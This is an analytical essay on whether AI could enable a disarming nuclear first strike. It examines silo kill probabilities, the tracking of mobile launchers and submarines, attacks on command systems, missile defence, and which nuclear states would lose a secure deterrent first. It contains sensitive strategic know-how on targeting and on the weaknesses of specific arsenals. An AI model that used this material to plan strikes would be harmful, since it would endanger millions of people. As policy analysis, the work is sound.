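If the survivor is a missile submarine, it can answer with dozens of warheads.

The outcomes may not be independent, however. An AI system might have a 97 per cent chance of finding all 100 targets and a 3 per cent chance of having a blind spot that hides 33 of them. On average it would still miss about one target in 100, but the attacker would now face either complete success or disaster. A government could not find out by practising which kind of system it had, because nobody can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's submarines and launchers.

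### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so it needs warheads accurate enough to destroy them and fast enough to arrive before the defender launches the missiles inside.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, calculated the chance that one American warhead would destroy a typical silo, built to withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. For the best land-based missile, the chance rose from about 54 per cent in 1985 to above 74 per cent in 2017. For the best submarine-launched warhead, it rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent, though a summary of the same research, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives the last figure as about 90 per cent. These gains in accuracy came from better guidance and more exact measurement of the submarines' own positions, and owed little to AI.

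Accuracy also reduces an old problem called fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion can destroy the next warhead. To avoid this, warheads aimed at the same silo have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart. Within six to eight seconds, the first explosion also raises a cloud of debris that can wreck later arrivals and takes about 20 minutes to settle. Planners could therefore use at most two warheads per silo. Near misses were the main difficulty because they left the silo intact but still raised the cloud. Modern warheads nearly always either hit the target or fail on the way, and those that fail raise no cloud, so an attacker can send three or more.

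The next table applies this to 200 silos, assuming that each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of success and that failures are independent.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Average silos that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | practically zero |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 600 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.3 | 73% |

With the 1985 land-based missile and two warheads per silo, about 42 silos would have survived.

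Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which would kill fewer civilians. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that a warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power. If the typical miss distance halves, a warhead with an eighth of the power can destroy the same target. The miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, so a sixty-fourth of the power needed then would now be enough. Smaller warheads that explode in the air create little fallout. Pimpale thinks this could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the moral barrier to launching one.

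Silos are still protected by the chance that their owner launches the missiles before they are hit, which China's warning system would probably allow. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that submarines near the enemy's coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. He thinks AI is unlikely to hack the warning systems outright but could find software flaws that delay or confuse them. The essay also cites a secret 1983 American study which found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. So silos were becoming vulnerable long before modern AI, and the Soviet Union, like other nuclear states, also relied on mobile weapons.

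### Mobile launchers and the cost of delay

A truck that carries a nuclear missile is easy to destroy if the attacker knows where it is when the warhead lands. Delay makes that hard. If a launcher travels at 60 km/h and the attacker loses sight of it, the area it could have reached after a time t is a circle:

Area = π × (60 × t)²

Fifteen minutes after it was last located, a mobile missile launcher may have driven up to 15 km and could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square km. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China, the area is about 2,800 square km.

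Suppose one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover the smaller circle and 100 to cover the larger one. Even after a delay of only 15 minutes, it would need at least 2,500 warheads against 100 launchers, more than the roughly 1,770 the United States has deployed.

The attacker cannot easily solve this by steering the warhead after launch. Press notes that American nuclear missiles generally do not accept outside guidance signals, because an enemy could use the same channel to corrupt the weapon. He recalls a nuclear specialist wishing that enemies let their weapons receive such signals, because "we'd be in there in a minute."

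Knowing the terrain helps an attacker much more, because heavy launchers have to use strong roads. If the launcher in the example were on a single road with no junctions, after 15 minutes it would be somewhere on a 30 km stretch, which five warheads could cover. AI can help an attacker narrow the search from the circle to the road. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and that China parades its launchers in public, which gives developers images to train recognition software. He called this a proven use of AI.

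American intelligence was working on the same problem in the 1980s, as Long and Green (2015) describe in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. According to a declassified official history, the standard was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them.

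The Soviet launchers weighed more than 100 tons and travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. The crews probably used radio to communicate with each other and with headquarters. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but analysts who followed the signals for years might learn which patrol sites the crews used. A missile would then have to reach the site before the launcher left. A 1988 study found that the Air Force could cut the time needed to re-aim ten missiles to just under 12 minutes. How well these methods would have worked is still secret.

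Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green think the comparison is misleading because nobody had mapped the Iraqi hiding places beforehand and the launcher crews avoided radio by using landlines and couriers. The pilots also carried conventional bombs, which need a more exact target position than a nuclear warhead does. But Long and Green's argument applies best to a country that an attacker has watched for a long time. Launcher crews could also stay off the radio as the Iraqis did, though their leaders would then have somewhat less control over them.

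To assess recent conditions, Lieber and Press relied on a model of how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. According to Ludvik (2017) in *Article Review 88*, they acknowledge in a footnote that the results cannot be applied directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

An attack without warning would avoid much of the problem of tracking mobile launchers. Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so Pimpale argues that they would be parked at known locations when a surprise strike came. Tracking matters once a crisis has dispersed them. A state that keeps some launchers dispersed every day is therefore much better protected than one that waits for a warning.

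Another weakness of hiding is that a force can become vulnerable without its owner noticing. Lieber and Press say that a breakthrough in detection might expose an arsenal "almost overnight". Better software for reading existing satellite pictures would be a breakthrough of this kind, because nothing visible would change.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Radar doesn't work underwater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

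Soviet submarines were easier to follow. The United States laid a network of microphones on the seabed, called SOSUS, that relied on a layer of the ocean in which sound can travel hundreds of miles without fading much. The layer exists because sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises, which bends the sound back and forth. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or American attack submarines then found it. Long and Green report that American forces sometimes followed a submarine for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the Soviet boats they were trailing at least three times. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

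The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in home waters too shallow for this kind of listening. The United States then towed long sonar arrays closer to those waters and reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said the Navy could identify each Soviet submarine and knew whether it was in port or at sea. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any time, since finding the weapons is only part of the task. But their history shows that most outside experts were too confident in hidden forces.

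AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues, such as sounds, the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the surface wake that radar satellites may detect. It would need a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a sensor network picks up a million unexplained signals a day while five enemy submarines are at sea. If the software wrongly flags one harmless signal in 1,000, it reports 1,000 false submarines a day along with the five real ones. To report only five false ones, it could wrongly flag no more than one signal in 200,000. Repeated observations would help, because a real submarine keeps moving along a plausible path and most false signals do not.

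A submarine on patrol is slow, so a short delay matters less than it does with a missile truck. At 10 km/h, it could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square km after half an hour without contact. After a day, the area is about 180,000 square km, roughly three-quarters the size of the United Kingdom. An attacker therefore needs nearly continuous contact with every boat at sea at once.

Pimpale proposes tracking submarines with large constellations of satellites and with underwater drones. Radar satellites would look for wakes, which they can detect only in some conditions. Other satellites would use laser pulses, which can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres but need clear weather. The drones would follow each submarine after a satellite had found it. He acknowledges that satellites alone could not keep track of the submarines, so the plan depends on the drones.

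Winter-Levy doubts that the drones could do it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and an attacker would have to put some of its sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who works through the likely moves and countermoves and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

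Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Ludvik observes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on evidence about Soviet submarines in the Cold War, which shows how vulnerable submarines were then but not how vulnerable they are now. Stefanick's forecast seems more likely to be right, because Pimpale's argument depends on several unproven technologies working together across whole oceans. Stefanick's forecast is less likely to hold if one country's AI improves so fast that the others have no time to respond.

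### Command systems and fallback orders

An attacker that cannot destroy every weapon might try to stop the order to fire by disabling the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Lalwani, the American NC3 network consists of more than 150 systems. AI can do little to make some kinds of NC3 systems more vulnerable. For example, a command bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knows where it is.

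Software is more exposed because AI systems are already good at finding flaws in code. Pimpale mentions Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. Long and Green cite an account of a possible precedent from before AI, in which American eavesdroppers discovered a weakness that would have let the United States block orders from the Soviet high command to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed it later. A routine repair could ruin a war plan that relied on such a flaw, perhaps without the attacker knowing.

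In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gives other reasons to doubt such a cyberattack. The attacker would have to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the intrusion were discovered, it could look like the start of a war. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real system, so it would have to build a copy from whatever its spies had learned.

Even a strike that killed a state's leaders might not prevent retaliation, because some states have arranged for it to happen without them. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to fire. Russia's Perimeter system, described earlier, serves the same purpose, and under both arrangements losing contact with the capital is a reason to retaliate.

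Cutting communications is therefore mainly a way to gain time. A 20-minute delay could be decisive against missiles in silos, because the attacker's warheads would reach them in that time, but it would achieve almost nothing against a submarine that can stay hidden for weeks.

Nuclear command systems are also at risk in conventional wars. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the way the United States fights such wars makes it likely to hit an enemy's nuclear command systems even when it is trying to avoid escalation.

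### Missile defence

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would stop each one about 96 per cent of the time. The 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. A single surviving submarine could carry several times that many warheads.

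AI could predict a warhead's path sooner, help tell real warheads from decoys and speed up the design of lighter interceptors. But recognition software has to learn from examples, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests. Some of the biggest recent progress has come from hardware. Press writes that new semiconductors have made the radars on American ships 35 times more sensitive. A few ships can now protect a much larger area, and longer warning can give a crew time to see whether its first shot missed before firing again.

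Pimpale proposes making up for the small number of interceptors by putting about 100,000 of them in orbit. So many are needed partly because satellites circle the Earth, and only a few would be near a given launch site at any moment. The United States abandoned a similar idea in the 1980s and 1990s because it was too expensive. Winter-Levy said that a system able to stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, about three times the estimate for Golden Dome given earlier. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered in other ways, such as by Russia's Poseidon torpedo or as a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

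### Would cheap engineering remove the limits?

Pimpale attributes almost every obstacle described above to cost. Satellites that see through cloud, underwater drones and interceptors in orbit all rest on known principles, but governments have not built enough of them because they are too expensive. He expects the cost of military hardware to fall by a factor of about ten if AI does most of the design, testing paperwork and management, even without progress in robotics.

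His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, which covers materials, parts, technicians and some engineers.

These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale claims. If AI made all of the research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the direct costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper too, such as star trackers, devices that tell a satellite which way it is facing. They can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components, because the makers spread the cost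 of design and testing over few sales. Large price cuts are plausible for specialised electronics but less so for fuel, metal and launch pads. A country that bought 100,000 interceptors would also get lower prices through mass production, with or without AI.

Pimpale concedes in the longer essay that research would eventually have to wait for physical experiments, such as sea trials of underwater drones, no matter how capable the AI. He still estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready in two to five years. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt it.

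A programme on that scale would be hard to hide. Winter-Levy distinguishes between using AI to analyse existing intelligence better, which rivals might not notice, and large projects such as filling the sea with sensors, which they would see in time to respond. Pimpale's plan needs both, but the large, visible projects are its most important parts. He suggests disguising weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres, but admits that espionage could expose the scheme.

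The attacker's leaders would also have to act on what the AI found. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe it and be willing to risk the country on it, launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation nobody had ever tried. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

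Pimpale replies that the leading state might never need to fire. It could build its forces openly and let its rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. But the rival would also know that the system was untested, and might reasonably refuse to give in to a threat that the other side's president would hesitate to carry out. The threat would work best if the rival government's own engineers had told it that its submarines were no longer safe.

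Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out a dangerous period, which they say depends on whether one country turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can protect their forces. A sudden leap in AI could cause such a period, although armies need time to test new systems and change their plans. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

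### Would destroying 90 per cent be enough?

All of this assumes that an attacker wants to destroy the entire arsenal. Many strategists think it could gain a good deal from destroying most of it, which is far easier, and American policy has long aimed at such damage limitation. The 1985 goal of hitting 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles would make little sense if partial destruction were not useful.

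According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that once a rival has enough surviving weapons to devastate a country, the exact number hardly matters. If the United States destroyed 90 per cent of China's 620 warheads, about 62 would remain, enough to ruin the largest American cities. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They add that rivals will take American threats to escalate more seriously if they believe the United States can limit the damage.

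A simple comparison shows where the two sides part. Let the harm from a full enemy attack be 100. Suppose a first strike would destroy 90 per cent of the enemy's weapons, and the rest would certainly come back and do harm of 10. In peacetime the strike makes no sense, because the attacker would suffer 10 for nothing. In a crisis, the leader believes there is a chance q that the enemy will attack first. Waiting then carries an expected harm of q × 100, so striking looks better whenever:

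q > 10 / 100, or 10 per cent

This calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill in the other country and the political consequences, both of which should make a leader more reluctant. It also assumes that a tenth of the weapons would do a tenth of the harm. If the enemy aimed its surviving weapons at the biggest cities, they might do half the harm of a full attack, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Much of the argument depends on how much harm the first few dozen warheads would do.

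The ability to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's nuclear forces therefore does little to make conquest attractive in peacetime, but it could make a crisis much more dangerous. Each side would have a reason to strike if it feared the other was about to, and AI might add to that fear by making both sides unsure how many of their weapons would survive. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) accept that the benefits of planning for damage limitation against a small arsenal might outweigh the dangers under a narrow set of conditions. But they warn the United States not to rely on this capability for a more assertive foreign policy, because that would make nuclear war more likely.

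Past crises give some reassurance that leaders will hold back from attacking vulnerable nuclear arsenals. Ludvik notes that it has always been doubtful whether small arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies considered attacking them in several crises but never did. He attributes this restraint to conventional forces, alliances, geography and norms as well as nuclear weapons. Yet governments do not seem to trust that it will last. Press observes that almost every nuclear state has insisted on an arsenal that is sure to survive. For years China was the exception, accepting a force that an enemy might have destroyed, but it no longer does.

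## Which nuclear states would lose a secure deterrent first

If AI makes nuclear forces easier to find, some of the nine nuclear states will lose their secure deterrent long before others. The order depends partly on the attacker, because an arsenal that is safe from one rival may be exposed to another.

Kristensen and Korda think India's oldest missile submarine, *Arihant*, carries only a short-range missile, which could reach Pakistan from the Indian Ocean but not China's main cities. The submarine therefore gives India some protection against Pakistan but almost none against China.

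China's submarines have a similar problem. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres, so they can threaten India or Russia from waters close to home. But according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a submarine would have to sail north from its base, probably to the Bohai Sea, to hit even the north-western part of the continental United States, and it would have to pass Japan to hit Washington, DC. Western officials have said privately that American, Japanese, Australian and British forces already try to track these submarines.

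Deterrence also depends on how much damage the attacker can bear. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter points out that an AI system could accept losing 99 per cent of its side if the rest could rebuild from backups. The author replies that states which care about their civilians are much easier to threaten, and worries that a government that had automated its industry might care less about them. If so, the same few surviving warheads could deter some attackers but not others. No attacker this tolerant of losses exists yet, so the comparison below assumes governments that would regard the loss of several cities as a disaster.

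### What makes an arsenal hard to destroy

A deterrent's security depends more on the number of separate targets an attacker must hit than on the number of warheads. The United States has about 970 warheads on its submarines, but a single attack on a naval base could destroy every boat in port there, so the survival of the submarine force depends on how many boats are at sea. Mobile missile launchers are likewise well protected once they disperse but easy targets in their garrisons.

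The size of a country's territory and its access to the sea determine how much room its nuclear forces have to hide. Russia is about 140 times the size of North Korea, which is smaller than England. An adversary searching for a country's submarines has a smaller area to watch if the country has a short coastline or if the submarines must pass close to a rival's shores.

Early warning helps a state fire its land-based missiles before they are hit, but only if the missiles are ready to launch. China, India and Pakistan keep nearly all their warheads apart from their launchers, so a few minutes' warning of a surprise attack would let them launch very few missiles. Warning would help more in a crisis, once they had put the warheads on the missiles.

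A state's own AI and industrial base affects whether it can repair a weakness once a rival has found one. Britain is an example of a state whose industry has fallen behind. Delays in overhauling its four submarines have stretched their patrols from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, according to reports that Kristensen and Korda cite. Britain also has not successfully test-launched its missile for more than a decade.

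### The nine arsenals against their likely adversaries

The table applies these criteria to each state and the rival it has most reason to fear. Most of the figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The security judgements are rough, and the last column shows how much confidence each deserves.

| State | Likely adversary | What the attacker has to find | Early warning and AI base | Second strike today | Confidence |
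|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | United States | About 60 warheads on land, in a small country | No warning satellites; little AI industry | Weak | Medium |
| Pakistan | India | About 170 warheads in storage; mobile missiles and aircraft; no working sea-based force | No warning satellites; little AI industry | Probably adequate | Low |
| India | China | About 190 warheads, mostly in storage; three submarines, with perhaps one on occasional patrol | Limited warning; large software industry | Probably adequate | Low |
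| Israel | Iran | About 90 warheads for missiles and aircraft, possibly also submarines | Good warning; strong AI research | Secure, since Iran has no nuclear weapons | High |
| Britain | Russia | One submarine at sea with about 40 warheads | Relies on American warning; strong AI research | Secure while that boat stays hidden | Medium |
| France | Russia | At least one submarine at sea; about 50 aircraft | Relies partly on allies for warning; some AI industry | Secure | Medium |
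| China | United States | 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles; six noisy submarines | New warning satellites; strong AI industry | Probably secure | Medium |
| Russia | United States | About 1,600 warheads on silo, mobile and submarine missiles, in the world's largest country | Satellites and radars; weak AI industry | Secure | High |
| United States | Russia | 400 silo missiles; 14 submarines, about 12 of them in service at a time | Satellites and radars; leading AI industry | Secure | High |

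Several of these judgements would change with a different adversary. Israel has a tiny territory and few warheads, and would be badly exposed to a superpower. Pakistan's arsenal is probably adequate against India, which has about as many warheads and limited means of watching all of Pakistan. It would be less secure against the United States, which has far better satellites and enough warheads to hit every suspected site.

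Pakistan's storage arrangements are also a weakness. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that none of its warheads are on missiles and that most are in central storage in the south of the country. An attacker that knew the storage sites would have only a few targets until Pakistan dispersed the weapons. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess as having nuclear missions. Kimball mentions this attack when he warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation. The fighting tells us little about whether India could disarm Pakistan, because both governments deliberately kept it conventional, according to Kristensen and Korda.

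Confidence is low for India and Pakistan because both governments publish little. North Korea is also secretive, but its weaknesses are easier to see. It has few warheads and no known missile submarine on patrol, and its main adversary has the best sensors in the world.

### One submarine at sea or three

Britain depends on a single hidden submarine, and a small calculation shows how much safer it would be with more. Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of tracking any given submarine at any moment. A state with one boat at sea then loses its deterrent 10 per cent of the time. If it has three at sea, and the enemy's success against one boat has no bearing on the others, it loses its deterrent only when the enemy tracks all three:

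0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent of the time

Keeping three submarines at sea instead of one makes a state a hundred times safer, but it is expensive. Britain needs four submarines to keep one at sea, so at the same ratio it would need twelve to keep three there.

The calculation assumes that the three boats are independent, which is unlikely. An enemy that learned to detect one submarine, for example by using AI to combine faint signals from many sensors, could probably detect the others in the same way. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has made such a breakthrough and can track every boat. If it has not, each boat runs a separate risk of about 5.3 per cent, which keeps the total risk to any one boat at 10 per cent. The chance that the enemy is tracking all three is then:

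0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501, or about 5 per cent

The two extra boats now only halve the risk. The next table gives the results for different numbers of submarines.

| Submarines at sea | No shared risk | 1% chance of a breakthrough | 5% chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | practically zero | 1.0% | 5.0% |

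Once a state has two or three missile submarines at sea, adding more does little to reduce the risk that one detection method will find them all. Adding a different kind of weapon, such as truck-mounted missiles, helps more, because a method for finding submarines will not necessarily find trucks. Russia and China have both, while Britain has only submarines. France has submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, but the aircraft are easy targets at their bases unless they disperse in time.

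The probabilities are invented, and the real chance of a breakthrough could be much lower than 5 per cent.

Some nuclear states do not always have a missile submarine at sea. The US Defense Department describes China's patrols as "near-continuous", but satellite pictures from 8 March 2026 show four of its six missile submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard. On that day China's deterrent depended entirely on its land-based missiles and a few bombers.

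### China's experience of an uncertain second strike

China accepted a vulnerable nuclear arsenal for decades. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's forces against a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" and concluded that China needs very little certainty to regard its deterrent as effective.

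A 2019 talk on the same model at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offered two explanations: Chinese strategy relies heavily on the nuclear taboo, the moral and political barrier to using these weapons, and it puts political control ahead of survivability. Keeping warheads away from the missiles makes an unauthorised launch much harder but slows retaliation.

Models of this kind multiply the number of warheads by the chance that each one survives the attack, works properly and gets past missile defences. Suppose an attack destroys 95 per cent of an arsenal, 80 per cent of the surviving warheads work and three-quarters of those get through. From a force of 50 warheads, the average number that arrive is:

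50 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.5

If each warhead independently had a 3 per cent chance of arriving, an average of 1.5 would arrive from a force of 50 and 12 from a force of 400. The chance that none arrived would be about 22 per cent for the smaller force and roughly one in 200,000 for the larger. As with submarines, a shared weakness would make the larger force less safe than these figures imply. But an attacker willing to gamble against 50 warheads would probably not do so against 400.

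Some doubt in an attacker's mind may not be enough for a secure deterrent. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls this doubt "first strike uncertainty" and argues that it has to pass a threshold. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons. Wu says that both superpowers began to believe China could retaliate only after it deployed a new intermediate-range missile in the mid-1970s, and that Chinese leaders became confident only in the mid-1980s. This qualifies Waltz's claim that an attacker needs near certainty. As Waltz would expect, the Soviet Union did not attack, but China's weapons did not prevent the threat.

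In the 2019 talk, Wu judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, because China had the money and technical skill to respond. Cunningham and Fravel had already warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American weapons programmes could press China to enlarge its forces or adopt a launch-on-warning policy. In *China and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Talmadge thought that China was modernising its arsenal mostly to make it more survivable. She noted that the United States has long resisted accepting mutual vulnerability with China. If American leaders do not accept it, they may keep looking for a way to disarm China, and Chinese leaders have reason to assume that they will.

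China's recent build-up has made its deterrent more secure. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists 343 silos and 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Attacking the silos alone with three warheads each would take more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,370 warheads the United States has on ballistic missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think China can also hide launchers in tunnels across large mountain ranges, making it "impossible" for even a large nuclear power to prevent all retaliation.

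Even so, China's arsenal has weaknesses that the number of launchers hides:

- **Submarines.** Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged China's Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. One estimate made the first boats about 100 times louder than the quietest American or Russian ones. Later versions are probably quieter, but the next class is late.
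- **Corruption.** American intelligence concluded in early 2024 that some of the new silos had lids that would not open properly. Kristensen and colleagues found satellite pictures from that spring of more than 30 silos under covers, which probably hid repairs.
- **Readiness.** The US Defense Department says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, but it is unclear whether any carry warheads. Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers may have made him less willing to hand warheads to the Rocket Force in peacetime.

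Kristensen and colleagues reply to the last point that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to mount its warheads. This is reasonable, but it makes China's safety depend on recognising the danger early. An attacker with a sudden advantage in AI would have a reason to strike before any crisis began.

In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2022) rates the risk that a major conventional war between the two countries would accidentally turn nuclear as extremely low. He thinks China's forces and command system are robust enough that its leaders would be unlikely to fire their missiles for fear of losing them. He adds that both sides would have to plan and fight with restraint. China would find it harder to count on such restraint if American sensors could follow every launcher.

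### Whether Russia or China would lose its deterrent first

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks the nuclear states by how easily the United States could overcome them if it had a large lead in AI. The smaller nuclear states are the easiest, Russia is harder and China is the hardest. According to the essay, the United States probably could not overcome China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces until the pace of invention slowed.

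The essay treats six very different small nuclear states much alike, as having fewer warheads, less varied forces and more dependence on others. That is broadly true, but Britain and France keep submarines hidden at sea and North Korea does not. Britain and France's likely adversary is Russia, which is weak in AI, and the United States has no evident reason to disarm either country. A ranking that assumes an American attacker is therefore a poor guide to the danger they face.

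Small arsenals may also be harder to block with missile defence than the essay's ranking implies. By the essay's calculation, the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean intercontinental missile. An American attack would therefore depend mainly on finding the launchers before they fired, which is much easier in North Korea than in Russia or China.

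The table above rates Russia's forces as more secure than China's, whereas the essay puts China ahead, mainly because the table describes forces as they are now and the essay considers which state could keep up as the technology changed. Russia has far more warheads ready to fire, better submarines and long experience of protecting mobile missiles, but its ability to replace these forces is less impressive. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its tests. The submarine programme has gone better, and in July 2025 the navy received the eighth of twelve planned Borei-class missile submarines.

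Whether Russia or China would become vulnerable first therefore depends on how the American lead developed. If AI advanced suddenly within two or three years, neither state could build much in time, and Russia's existing forces would give it the better chance of keeping a secure deterrent. If the United States stayed well ahead for 15 or 20 years, China could adapt and Russia might not. Russia could also get help from China, as the essay mentions. The two countries already appear to cooperate on military technology. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2024 Financial Times report in which US naval researchers said that Russia was helping China make its next missile submarine quieter.

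### Where the pressure to keep up would return

North Korea would probably be the first nuclear state to lose its secure second strike. A state in that position would again have to worry about conquest, and so about falling behind in conventional and AI-enabled forces. North Korea might not be conquered, since it survived for decades before it had nuclear weapons, but its leaders would have much less reason to trust the arsenal that now lets them ignore a far richer rival.

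The security of Pakistan's deterrent depends on what India can obtain from others. India does not lead in AI, but it has had an agreement to receive American geospatial intelligence since 2020. It could also buy or copy better software for reading satellite pictures much more easily than it could acquire a fleet of submarines. If India learned to follow Pakistan's launchers, Pakistan would face a stronger conventional army without the deterrent it built to hold that army back. It would then need to modernise quickly, with a small economy and hardly any AI industry.

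The states with the least secure arsenals are also among those least able to compete in AI. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces, which fits their position because a rule that orders retaliation automatically costs far less than a modern army. Such a state might automate nuclear retaliation first and leave its farms, schools and tax offices unchanged.

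No rival has shown that it can track American submarines, so AI would have to improve Russian or Chinese sensors enormously before the United States could realistically fear conquest. China is under more pressure to adopt AI quickly, because its most capable adversary, the United States, also leads in AI and has not accepted that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. If China adopted AI slowly, it would be relying on the United States continuing to doubt that a first strike could work.

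## Answering a counterforce threat: cheap countermeasures or AI adoption

A state that fears for its second strike can adopt AI to keep up with the attacker or use simpler means to make its weapons harder to hit. If nets, decoys and extra launchers are enough, AI-enabled counterforce does little to bring back the pressure to delegate. But even without advanced AI, some of the stronger measures leave people less time to decide or move the decision to a machine.

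### Hiding launchers from better sensors

In his MIT doctoral thesis, Thomas MacDonald (2021) modelled the use of radar satellites to track mobile missile launchers. He simulated constellations of different sizes, estimated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculated how the attacker would spread its warheads over the places a launcher might have reached. In his model, tracking took at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also identified several countermeasures that cost little or that states already have, and concluded that such satellites were unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

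Lalwani described some of these measures to 80,000 Hours, drawing on a later paper by MacDonald. A state can hang netting over its roads, build decoys or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

Netting works against radar if it contains a fine metal mesh, because the mesh reflects the signal and the satellite detects only the cover. The attacker then has to target the whole covered stretch. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, as in the earlier example, it clears 6 km of road, so an attacker would need only about 170 warheads for 1,000 km of covered road. Covering 10,000 km would raise that to about 1,700, nearly every warhead the United States has deployed. At an invented price of $500,000 per km, netting for 10,000 km would cost $5 billion, a few per cent of the price of MacDonald's satellites. It would also need constant repair.

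Attacking satellites opens gaps in coverage. According to a research proposal on the Stanton Foundation's website, gaps of tens of minutes would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen. Attacking satellites is a measure for a war or a severe crisis, since their owner might see it as the start of something worse.

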